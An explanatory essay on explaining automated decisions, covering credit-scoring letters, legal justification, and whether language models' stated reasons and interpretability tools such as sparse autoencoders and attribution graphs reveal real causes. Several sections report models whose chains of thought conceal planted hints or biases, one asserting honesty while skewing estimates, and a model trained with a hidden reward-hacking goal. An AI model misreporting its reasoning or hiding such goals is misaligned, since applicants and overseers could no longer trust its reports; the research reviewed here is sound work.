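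A few questions would be enough for Ms Weber's three facts. If the model had 87 input variables, she would have to choose her questions carefully, because unlimited questions might let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Huang and Grote suggest publishing which variables matter most on average and providing case workers who have legal, statistical and specialist knowledge. The case workers would be expensive and would need to be independent of the lender, but someone like the man with thalassaemia may not find the relevant question without help.

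### Would a justification serve people better?

Even with all this evidence, Ms Weber would not know why the lender is allowed to hold a missed payment against her. She would learn that from the legal justification that Górski wants consumers to receive. Górski distinguishes how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) from the reasons they can give for it (the context of justification), and technical methods describe only the context of discovery.

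Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge who uses an expert witness. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but they can't justify a judgment merely by citing the expert's conclusion. A bank shouldn't be able to justify a refusal by citing a score alone either.

To meet this standard, Ms Weber's lender would have to expand its letter to include evidence that missed payments predict default. It would also have to explain why it deducts another 15 points if the person has also moved, and why it set the threshold at 70. Finally, it would have to show that a recent move is a relevant financial or economic circumstance under the Consumer Credit Directive. These additions would give her new grounds to object. If the lender had no evidence for the extra 15 points, she could challenge the rule even though every fact in her file was correct.

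But a justification can conceal how the model decided. Suppose the real reason for Ms Weber's low score was her postcode. The lender could still write a persuasive letter about her missed payment and cite the right provisions. If she then produced her receipt, the lender would correct the record, but the model would refuse her again because of her postcode.

A lender can rerun its model without the missed payment and see whether the result changes, so it has no good excuse for giving reasons that played no part in the score. This makes it different from a judge, whose deliberations nobody can rerun without one of the facts. An appeal court has to work with the judge's written reasons, and if those are flawed, it may overturn the judgment.

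Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, but warns that these might be only "seemingly convincing". Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also want affected people to learn the norms and values behind a system. They distinguish justifications based on these from generated ones that merely rationalise a particular decision. A lender could respect that distinction by recording its reasons for each rule before using the rule, and then citing only the rules that affected the applicant's score. Ms Weber would then get a justification in Górski's sense as well as a faithful explanation, and could challenge either the rule or the facts.

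### What legal experts made of the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether the output of common explanation methods would help a bank customer. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. In the questionnaire, the experts acted as a bank's internal legal adviser and assessed explanations of credit refusals made by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

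All nine saw a SHAP overview of the whole model. They also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: SHAP values, counterfactuals from DiCE, and rules from a program called LORE. LORE gives one rule that accounts for the refusal and another that gives the changes that would have reversed it.

The experts generally thought the overview wouldn't help a customer contest a decision, and they were evenly split on the individual SHAP values. A small majority considered the counterfactuals suitable for contesting a decision, but not for checking whether it was lawful and fair. The experts gave as many negative answers as undecided ones about LORE's rules. Only six experts assessed the counterfactuals and only four assessed the rules, so the study can't establish which method is best.

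Their comments are more informative. One expert wrote that a counterfactual explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" because it showed how to qualify next time, but found it no help in assessing the risk of discrimination. It therefore offered recourse but little support for contesting the decision. Another expert thought customers could contest a decision even without understanding the SHAP values, because they would know where to inquire further.

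The experts assessed one correct refusal and one refusal of a customer whom the model had wrongly classed as high-risk, and their answers hardly differed between the two cases. This makes sense because the explanation methods describe what the model did in the same way whether it was right or wrong. To recognise the mistake, a person needs information that the model didn't have.

### Is reassurance a benefit or a danger?

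The affected person is the most likely to have that knowledge, but an explanation may make her less inclined to use it. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

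On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it reached the recommendation. The researchers attribute the greater trust mainly to people feeling respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

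The rulings were imagined, and people who have really lost a case might behave differently. Both groups that received an explanation also remained slightly above the middle of the scale, so they hadn't given up the idea of appealing. A description of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as an account of the recommendation itself, which reduced it by 0.93. This is worrying because a general description can't reveal an error in a particular person's file.

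Reassuring a person helps if the decision was right, because she avoids a hopeless appeal and the court has more time for other cases. If the decision was wrong, the same reassurance can lead her to give up her only chance of having it corrected. A lender may welcome fewer complaints in both cases, which gives it a reason to prefer a reassuring explanation to a revealing one.

Courts and lenders can show respect in other ways. In two earlier experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but that the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave more interpretable decisions. A hearing also lets the person point out a false record or an overlooked fact. The last sentence of the lender's letter gives Ms Weber a similar opportunity by inviting her to correct the facts and ask an employee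 to review the decision.

To test whether an explanation does more than reassure people, researchers could plant a false missed payment in half of the participants' files. A useful explanation should make those participants more likely to appeal and the others less likely. The Dublin figures are averages that don't separate people who had good grounds for an appeal from those who didn't. Without such a test, a lender can't treat a fall in complaints as evidence that its explanations work.

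## Can a language model's own stated reasons serve as the explanation?

Ms Weber's lender had to run separate calculations to explain its score, but a language model can produce a decision and a fluent reason for it in the same reply. Suppose the company that was hiring a warehouse manager uses such a model to screen applications. It gives the model the job advertisement and a CV, and the model replies, "Reject. The applicant has no experience of managing shifts." The company could paste the second sentence into a letter to the applicant, but the model may not have rejected the applicant for that reason.

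### How the reason comes about

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. In this system "Reject" comes first, and the model then generates the reason from the advertisement, the CV and the word "Reject". Lack of experience is a plausible reason for rejecting someone, so the model is likely to give it whether or not experience made "Reject" more likely than "Invite". If the applicant asks for reasons weeks later and the company asks the model again, the model has only the file and the decision to work from.

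The company can instead have the model reason in writing before it decides. This text, called a chain of thought, can influence the decision because it comes first. But the model still has the CV as input, so the applicant's name can affect the decision directly or affect which arguments the model writes down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can fail to reflect the computation. The text may justify an answer the model had already reached. Writing it may help the model compute, even though the words don't describe the computation. The choice and order of words may also carry information that human readers can't see.

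People have a similar problem. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes experimenters had secretly manipulated. The paper argues that a language model can be credited with writing a plausible rationale, but not with explaining its decision.

### Planting a hint

In the main test of faithfulness, researchers change the input in a way that alters the model's answer, then check whether its stated reasons mention the change. They first ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch. The faithfulness rate is the share of such switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

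In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2025, Anthropic researchers found faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is true.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young thinks the increase is probably due to more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate also varied with the type of hint: it was 79.4% for switches caused by a leaked answer key, but only 35.5% for those caused by a claim that the model had given the same answer before. An employer therefore can't assume that a published rate holds for its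 own system.

A rejected applicant would normally see only the final reply. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 responses that had followed a hint and searched them for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of them, such words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the reply, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. The search was crude because it counted words such as "source" and "evaluation", which a long chain of thought can contain by chance. Even so, the reply often did not mention the hint's influence.

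### Newer models

Recent models often ignore planted hints, which leaves researchers little to measure. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler influences. They asked models to estimate, for example, the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The question came with a note that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold or, in other runs, below it. A model that ignored the note would give an estimate that triggered the donation half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such estimates about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

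Gemini's reasoning often included open statements that it was aiming for the donation. Claude's often contained assurances that the estimate was honest, while the figure moved step by step to the side that favored the donation. An employer therefore shouldn't treat a statement such as "I am judging this candidate on merit alone" as evidence that the model did so.

In another of their experiments, coding agents, which are language models that can open files and run programs, graded texts that all came from the same model but were labelled as the work of different ones. The agents gave higher marks to texts labelled as the work of more capable models, and mostly didn't disclose this in their reports. In hiring, the name of a prestigious university could affect a CV's score in the same way. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's Claude Code but not from OpenAI's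 Codex.

Whether a model's stated reasons mention information that influenced its answer can also depend on where that information came from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models clues to a user's preferences, such as political views. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. When the clue came from the tool, every model more often followed the preference without saying so in its reasoning, by 3 to 21 percentage points. If a screening system can search a recruiter's emails, her remark about wanting "someone young" could therefore influence rejections without appearing in the stated reasons. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven of them but widened it in four.

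The newest models may be even harder to check. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI described a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic, however, found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models in its own tests. Neither Anthropic, OpenAI nor Google DeepMind publishes results for a full set of faithfulness tests.

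### The same CV under another name

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models decide whom to interview from 1,336 CVs. They made two versions of each CV that differed only in a detail such as the name or pronouns, and compared the decisions. They counted an influence as unstated if the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Five models had an unstated preference for women and five for applicants with Black-sounding names. The effects were mostly three to five percentage points, so the name did not change the decision for most applicants.

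One of the study's loan applications shows why such an influence is hard to notice. Claude Sonnet 4 gave different answers to two versions with identical finances, one of which included an extra sentence about the applicant's religion. The reasoning for the refusal treated the applicant's debts as too high for his income, while the reasoning for the approval treated the same debts as acceptable because he was otherwise creditworthy. Neither gave religion as a reason. An applicant who received only the refusal could not tell that anything was wrong.

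These models are no longer the newest, and the direction of a bias can depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six demographic groups. In all ten combinations of model and evaluator role, the average salary estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. An employer needs to run this kind of test on its own system, with the question it actually asks.

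### Stated reasons do carry information

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models questions such as whether an employee was likely to leave a company, and had each model explain its answer. Other models then predicted what the first would answer about a slightly different employee, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

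gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, for instance, the gain would be 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some access to how they reach their answers.

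However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the men. Explanations that are informative on average can help a company understand its system, but an applicant still can't be sure that his own letter is true.

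### Checking the reason against the model

EU law requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a generated sentence is not evidence of that by itself. Like Ms Weber's lender, the company can check the reason by changing the file and rerunning the model. But it should do so many times, because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, the same model can give different answers and different explanations for identical input. Suppose the job also requires a forklift certificate, and the company runs each version of the application 20 times, with these invented results:

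| Version of the application | Rejections in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 |
| Shift experience added | 18 |
| Forklift certificate added | 18 |
| Both added | 2 |
| Different first name | 19 |

The stated reason, no experience of managing shifts, is true but incomplete. Someone who tested only one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither requirement mattered. The last row shows no sign that the name influenced this rejection, but 20 runs can't detect a shift of three percentage points. To detect a shift that small, the company needs many pairs of matched CVs, as in the studies above, and it can test only for the influences it thinks of.

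A correct but incomplete explanation can harm the person who relies on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family who can't get public housing in the United States because their assets are too high and they own a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model's explanation included only the assets, so a family that reduced them and reapplied would be refused again. In six of the seven rule systems in the study, when several reasons for refusal applied, fixing only one almost never led to approval.

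The best commercial models named enough facts in 92% to 99% of such refusals. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, however, six of the nine strongest set-ups fell below 80%. Asking for every rule that led to the refusal improved the results. These models were explaining written rules they had been given, which is easier than explaining a decision of their own.

### Reasons that the employer adopts

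Some would say that this holds a model to a higher standard than a public official. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes a duty to give reasons under which the institution that issues a decision is answerable if the reasoning is poor or mistaken. On this view, a machine can draft the reasons, provided that the organisation checks them, adopts them as its own and is answerable for them.

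American administrative law requires agencies to stand by their stated reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) summarises the rule that courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave when it made the decision. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. If the warehouse company followed the same rule and the applicant proved they had shift experience, the company could not reject them for their spelling instead. It would also have to explain itself if it then hired someone without shift experience. Private employers are mostly not subject to such rules, so a law or the company's own policy would have to impose them.

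The argument is sound if a recruiter makes the decision herself. If she reads the CV, considers the draft and rejects the applicant because he has never managed shifts, the reason is hers and the model only helped her write it down, although the draft may still have swayed her. But if she approves 180 drafts in a batch, the applicant can't learn from her signature why he was rejected. Brandes cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe's suggestion that officials may need a way to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output.

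Adopting a model's draft reasons also doesn't reveal an influence that the draft leaves out. A conscientious loan officer could have checked and signed the refusal in the religion example, because every figure in it was correct. Unlike an official, a model can be rerun on the same case, so it is fair to expect a company to test the case under different names before adopting the model's reasons.

A duty to give reasons can also produce empty ones. EU law requires online platforms to explain why the content they remove breaks a rule. Brandes examined 25 published statements from 25 platforms, and the free text in 18 of them did not explain this. The sample is small, and a language model did the initial coding, but a company with 350 rejections to send would also be tempted to give empty reasons.

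### When the system acts in many steps

The screening system may do more than answer one question. An agent can open attachments, search databases, pass results to another model and send emails, and a mistake at any step can decide the outcome. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argue that companies will probably comply with explanation laws by reconstructing an agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes, rather than by presenting its chain of thought. A tool call is a request that the model sends to other software, such as a program that extracts text from a PDF. An invented record for the warehouse applicant might look like this:

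| Time | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | System receives the job advertisement and a two-page CV |
| 09:14:05 | Document reader returns the text of page 1 only |
| 09:14:21 | Language model returns "Reject" and the reason |
| 16:40:10 | Recruiter approves 180 rejections in one batch |
| 16:41:00 | System emails the applicant |

The second page of the CV lists a forklift certificate and four years of managing shifts. The model's reason was faithful, since the text it received contained no shift experience, but the decision was wrong. The record reveals the missing page, which even a perfect account of the model's reasoning would not have done. It also shows that the recruiter can hardly have read the CV, which helps the applicant argue that the decision was solely automated.

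A record of events doesn't show how the model weighed what it read. To find that out, the company has to rerun the step, so it must keep the exact input, instructions and settings, as well as access to the same version of the model, whether or not a logging law requires this. Syed and colleagues argue for this kind of reconstruction but haven't tested how well it works.

Records can be false or incomplete too. Brandes built automatic checks for decision records and found that a false record could pass all of them. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom had seen colleagues adjust or falsify records kept for accountability. An applicant who doubts a record may need an authority to compare it with evidence from outside the company, such as the email provider's copy of his application.

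### What the rejected applicant should receive

The company could write:

> Dear Mr Novak, we have rejected your application for the post of warehouse manager. A language model assessed it, and no employee read your CV. The job requires experience of managing shifts and a forklift certificate, and the model found neither in your application. Either gap alone would have led to a rejection. We attach the one-page text that the model used. If anything is missing or wrong, you can tell us, and a recruiter will read your full application.

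Mr Novak would see that the second page is missing. The letter lists both requirements, so he won't reapply after meeting only one. It leaves out the chain of thought, which could be long and misleading. The company should still keep that text, because a remark in it about his age, for example, would be important evidence if he complained.

Running 100 tests for each of 350 rejected applicants would take 35,000 runs. The company could instead test a large sample before it starts using the system and after every update, then rerun the file of anyone who questions a rejection. If changing the facts in the stated reason, alone or in combination, makes no difference to the result, the company should not send that reason. Instead, a recruiter should read the application, make a new decision and give her own reasons.

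## Does finding features inside a model explain its behaviour?

The warehouse company can rerun Mr Novak's application under another name, but that only tests for an influence somebody has already thought of. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, might also find others. Researchers in this field have extracted millions of features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that they associate with concepts such as Texas, rhyming words or harmful requests. If they found a feature for Czech surnames in the screening model, Mr Novak would want to know whether it led to his rejection, and a regulator would want to know whether it ever leads to anyone's. Answering either question would take much more evidence than the discovery of the feature.

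### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neural network contains computing units called neurons. For each text or image, a neuron produces a number called its activation. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the examples that activate it most and look for what they share, but often they seem to share nothing. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

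Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call such neurons polysemantic and give the usual explanation, superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons, and each neuron helps represent several concepts.

An invented model that reads CVs has two neurons and represents three concepts. A forklift certificate activates only the first neuron, and night shifts activate only the second. A Czech surname activates both, in the ratio 3 to 4. If the first neuron has an activation of 3, nobody can tell from that neuron alone whether the CV mentioned a certificate or a Czech surname, because the information is in the pattern across both neurons.

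### How a sparse autoencoder extracts internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network, which researchers train to describe the activations of the first. It has many more units than the layer it describes, ideally one for each concept, and only a few of them should be active at a time. Its input is the list of activations x. In the usual formula, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, it first computes the strength of each internal feature,

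f = g(W(x − b) + c)

where g typically turns negative numbers into zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from those strengths:

x̂ = Vf + b

Each column of V is the direction of one internal feature, meaning the pattern of neurons that represents it. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the following sum as small as possible over a large collection of texts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

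The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty proportional to the total strength of the features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every word, and no single feature would need to mean anything.

Suppose the two neurons have activations of 3 and 4. The directions are (1, 0) for a forklift certificate, (0, 1) for night shifts and (0.6, 0.8) for a Czech surname. A surname with strength 5 rebuilds the activations exactly, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. A certificate with strength 3 plus night shifts with strength 4 rebuilds them equally well. But the penalty is 5λ for the surname and 7λ for the other combination, so training favours the surname. If the CV came from an applicant named Jones with a forklift certificate and experience of night shifts, the autoencoder's output would wrongly include a Czech surname.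 Real models have thousands of neurons, which makes such coincidences rarer. Still, the rule that fewer active features make a better description is an assumption about how models store concepts.

Researchers then need to name the features, but there are far too many to do this by hand. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe the standard procedure in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. The description scores well if a language model can use it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to other passages. The label therefore describes what activates the feature and does not take into account how the feature affects the model's output.

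### Tracing one output through the model

To find out how a model uses its internal features, researchers look for a circuit, a group of components whose connections carry out a particular task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, introduced a method for drawing such a circuit as an "attribution graph" for one prompt and one output word. Unlike a SHAP or LIME attribution, the graph traces the steps between the input and the output.

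The method has five steps:

1. The researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to predict what the model's main computing blocks will produce from what goes into them, so its features can stand in for the neurons. The objective again adds a charge for active features to the reconstruction error.
2. They run the prompt and record the gap between the real activations and the transcoder's prediction. The gap enters the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
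3. They hold the model's attention fixed. Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one word to another.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection. A feature with strength 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2.
5. They delete the parts that matter least. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

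The graph describes a substitute that produces the same output as the model on this prompt, possibly through a different mechanism. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the model, and the researchers have to test it on the model itself.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might just have learned that "Austin" often follows "Dallas" and "capital".

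In the attribution graph, features related to Dallas activated features related to Texas. Features related to capitals activated other features that make the model output the name of a capital. Both paths led to features that make the model more likely to output "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model, by forcing it to a negative multiple of its normal strength, and measured the effect on the rest. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

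In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then output "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues later obtained similar results in another model, Llama 3.1, using its neurons directly.

This is better evidence than a model's own stated reasons, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the answer changed with it. But the graph also contained connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model used the two-step route and the shortcut at once. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes running in parallel in almost every prompt they studied.

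### Five claims that are easy to confuse

A provider that says it has found a feature for something could be describing very different findings. The table lists five claims, from weakest to strongest, about an imagined feature in the model that rejected Mr Novak.

| Claim | In Mr Novak's case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The feature exists | The model has an internal feature for Czech surnames | It responds to nearly all Czech surnames and little else, and the same method finds nothing comparable in an untrained network |
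| It was active here | It responded to his CV | A recording from his exact file, and a check of which words triggered it |
| It caused this output | It contributed to his rejection | Suppressing it in the original model changes the result, while suppressing unrelated features does not |
| It has that effect across a class of inputs | It lowers the chances of applicants for warehouse jobs in general | The same test on a representative sample of applications, including those where it had no effect |
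| Nothing else produces the behaviour | Czech origin has no other way of affecting the decisions | Tests that cover the whole class of applications and the whole model, including the parts nobody has interpreted |

None of these claims follows from the one above it. Sawant and Krejčí stress that finding information inside a model doesn't show how the model uses it. A language model that can write "Dear Mr Novak" has to represent his surname somewhere, even if the surname has no effect on its decisions.

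Mr Novak's explanation requires evidence of what caused his rejection. He doesn't need to know what the model does with other people's applications. Under the "actually applied" standard in EU law, a feature that was active but didn't affect the decision doesn't belong in his explanation. Suppose the provider suppresses the features for both missing requirements, the shift experience and the forklift certificate. It has to suppress them together because either gap alone was enough for a rejection. If rejections then fall from 19 in 20 runs to 3, and suppressing unrelated features of similar strength leaves rejections at 19, the provider has good evidence for the reasons in the letter.

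A regulator who asks whether the model ever uses ethnicity needs only one proven case to answer "yes". Answering "no" requires the strongest claim in the table, because it covers every application the model might receive and every route through which ethnicity could affect the result. A CV can reveal ethnicity through a name, birthplace, school, language or voluntary job at a cultural association, and the model may represent each of these separately.

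An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows how a correct causal finding can leave most of a behaviour unexplained. They studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from the scoring programs used in training by exploiting their known biases, one of which favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features related to these biases changed the answer to "vegetables", which showed that the features influenced it. But the attribution graph contained stronger routes to "chocolate" that didn't depend on those features. Training had apparently also given the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up. An auditor who stopped after the suppression test would have thought that the hidden goal explained the answer.

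### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. If a regulator picked 100 disputed rejections of job applications, the researchers might be able to say something useful about 25, possibly fewer because long CVs are harder to trace than one-line prompts.

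One problem is reconstruction error. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active for each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%, where zero would be perfect. This percentage is not the share of decisions the transcoder gets wrong, since the missing part may affect a decision a great deal or hardly at all. But an influence as small as the effect of names in the earlier CV experiments could easily be in the missing part.

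Ameisen and colleagues also tested the substitute without the error nodes. For a smaller model with 18 layers, it predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. This was a demanding test because they had excluded the prompts on which the model was most confident. When they intervened on both the substitute and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged quickly over further layers.

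The method fails on some prompts. When Claude was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of features that mark option B as correct. The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. In another case, a user disguised a request for harmful software with erratic spelling and capitalisation. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

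The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, which matters for Mr Novak. The model rejected him because its input contained no shift experience, so the decisive fact may be that a feature for shift experience was inactive. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters, or compare his CV with one that mentions shift work. They can't yet search tens of millions of inactive features for the one whose inactivity mattered.

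### Unreliable features and misleading labels

The features depend on how researchers train the autoencoder or transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They found no feature that was active in all twelve, only features that promote "during" in some of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder might therefore replace a single feature for Czech surnames with many narrow ones, such as one for Czech surnames in sports reports. An auditor who checked one feature would then see less of what the model does, even though the model had not changed.

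A general feature can also fail to respond to cases that more specific features cover. The researchers give the example of a feature that would probably be labelled "US cities" but doesn't respond to New York or Los Angeles, because those cities have their own features.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such failures are. For each feature, they gave a language model passages that activate the feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that also activate it. Most features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 were activated by half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 activated by a fifth or fewer.

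That is only about 6% of the interpretable features, but the study could test just 2,061 of the 10,000 features it sampled. The rest were too rare or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. People who compared the passages agreed that the failures were real, rating 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its known examples, against 83% of those that did activate it. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got wider, in all seven types the study compared.

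For a regulator, a feature with low sensitivity is worse than one that responds too often. Suppose a provider monitors a feature labelled "ethnic background" and reports that it did not activate for 98% of applicants. If the feature misses half of the CVs that reveal ethnicity, the regulator can infer little about any of those applicants from its inactivity.

Labels can also be wrong about what does activate a feature. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's earlier results on Llama 3.1, and their title refers to a coffee feature that also responded to coffins, presumably because the words begin alike. They managed to extract features and use them to change, or "steer", the model's output. But the effect depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context, and they had trouble telling features on similar themes apart. Even experts mislabel features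 in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude adds numbers, where they could check every possible input, and found that a feature they had thought was for sums ending in 5 was in fact for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They ask how much worse such errors must be for the many gradations of refusal, where nobody can check all the inputs, and ethnicity is at least as difficult a case.

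A readable feature may not reflect anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several methods for interpreting AI, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the meaning must come from patterns in the text or from the researcher reading the examples. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

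This makes a list of sensible-looking features weak evidence until someone has run the same method on an untrained copy of the model and found clearly fewer of them. Still, not every feature is an illusion, since a random network would not answer "Sacramento" when researchers swap its Texas features for California ones.

### The case for optimism

Some researchers now think much of the difficulty came from measuring neurons at the wrong point in the model. Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of autoencoder features with circuits made of ordinary neurons. Earlier comparisons had mostly examined the output of a model's computing blocks, where the neurons' activations are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons just before that mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Adding a better method for estimating each neuron's influence made them as compact as circuits of autoencoder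 features. Circuits of neurons also have no reconstruction error, because they don't need a second network.

The test task was grammatical. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". If m is the strength of that preference, the score of a circuit C is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the intact model. For m(C), the researchers set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation, and for m(∅) they do this to all of them. A circuit that does the whole job scores 1. They then reverse the test by disabling the circuit and leaving the other neurons running, which should give 0. If the preference is 5 in the intact model, 0 with every neuron averaged, 4.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 with only the rest, the two scores are 0.96 and 0.04. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on this task, and about 200 gave nearly perfect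 scores on both tests.

The reversed test is as close as published work comes to showing that nothing else produces a behaviour. It works because the class of inputs is tiny: the sentences followed four templates, and each had a known right answer. The same method would not work for testing whether a model relies on ethnicity when it reads CVs, because nobody can write templates for all the ways a CV might reveal it.

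Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further, arguing in an essay that superposition was largely a misdiagnosis and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In the last layer of one well-known image model, almost no neurons were readable until ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a blog post by testingthewaters (2026), cites another Goodfire result, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If most activity hardly matters, researchers have much less to explain. The blogger expects some of this to carry over to the leading laboratories' models, but notes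 that outsiders can't check because the designs are secret.

Another approach, which Arora and colleagues mention, is to train a model to have sparse circuits from the start instead of untangling it afterwards. A provider of a hiring or credit system might find this attractive because it would leave fewer paths to account for, the same reason SCHUFA chose twelve criteria.

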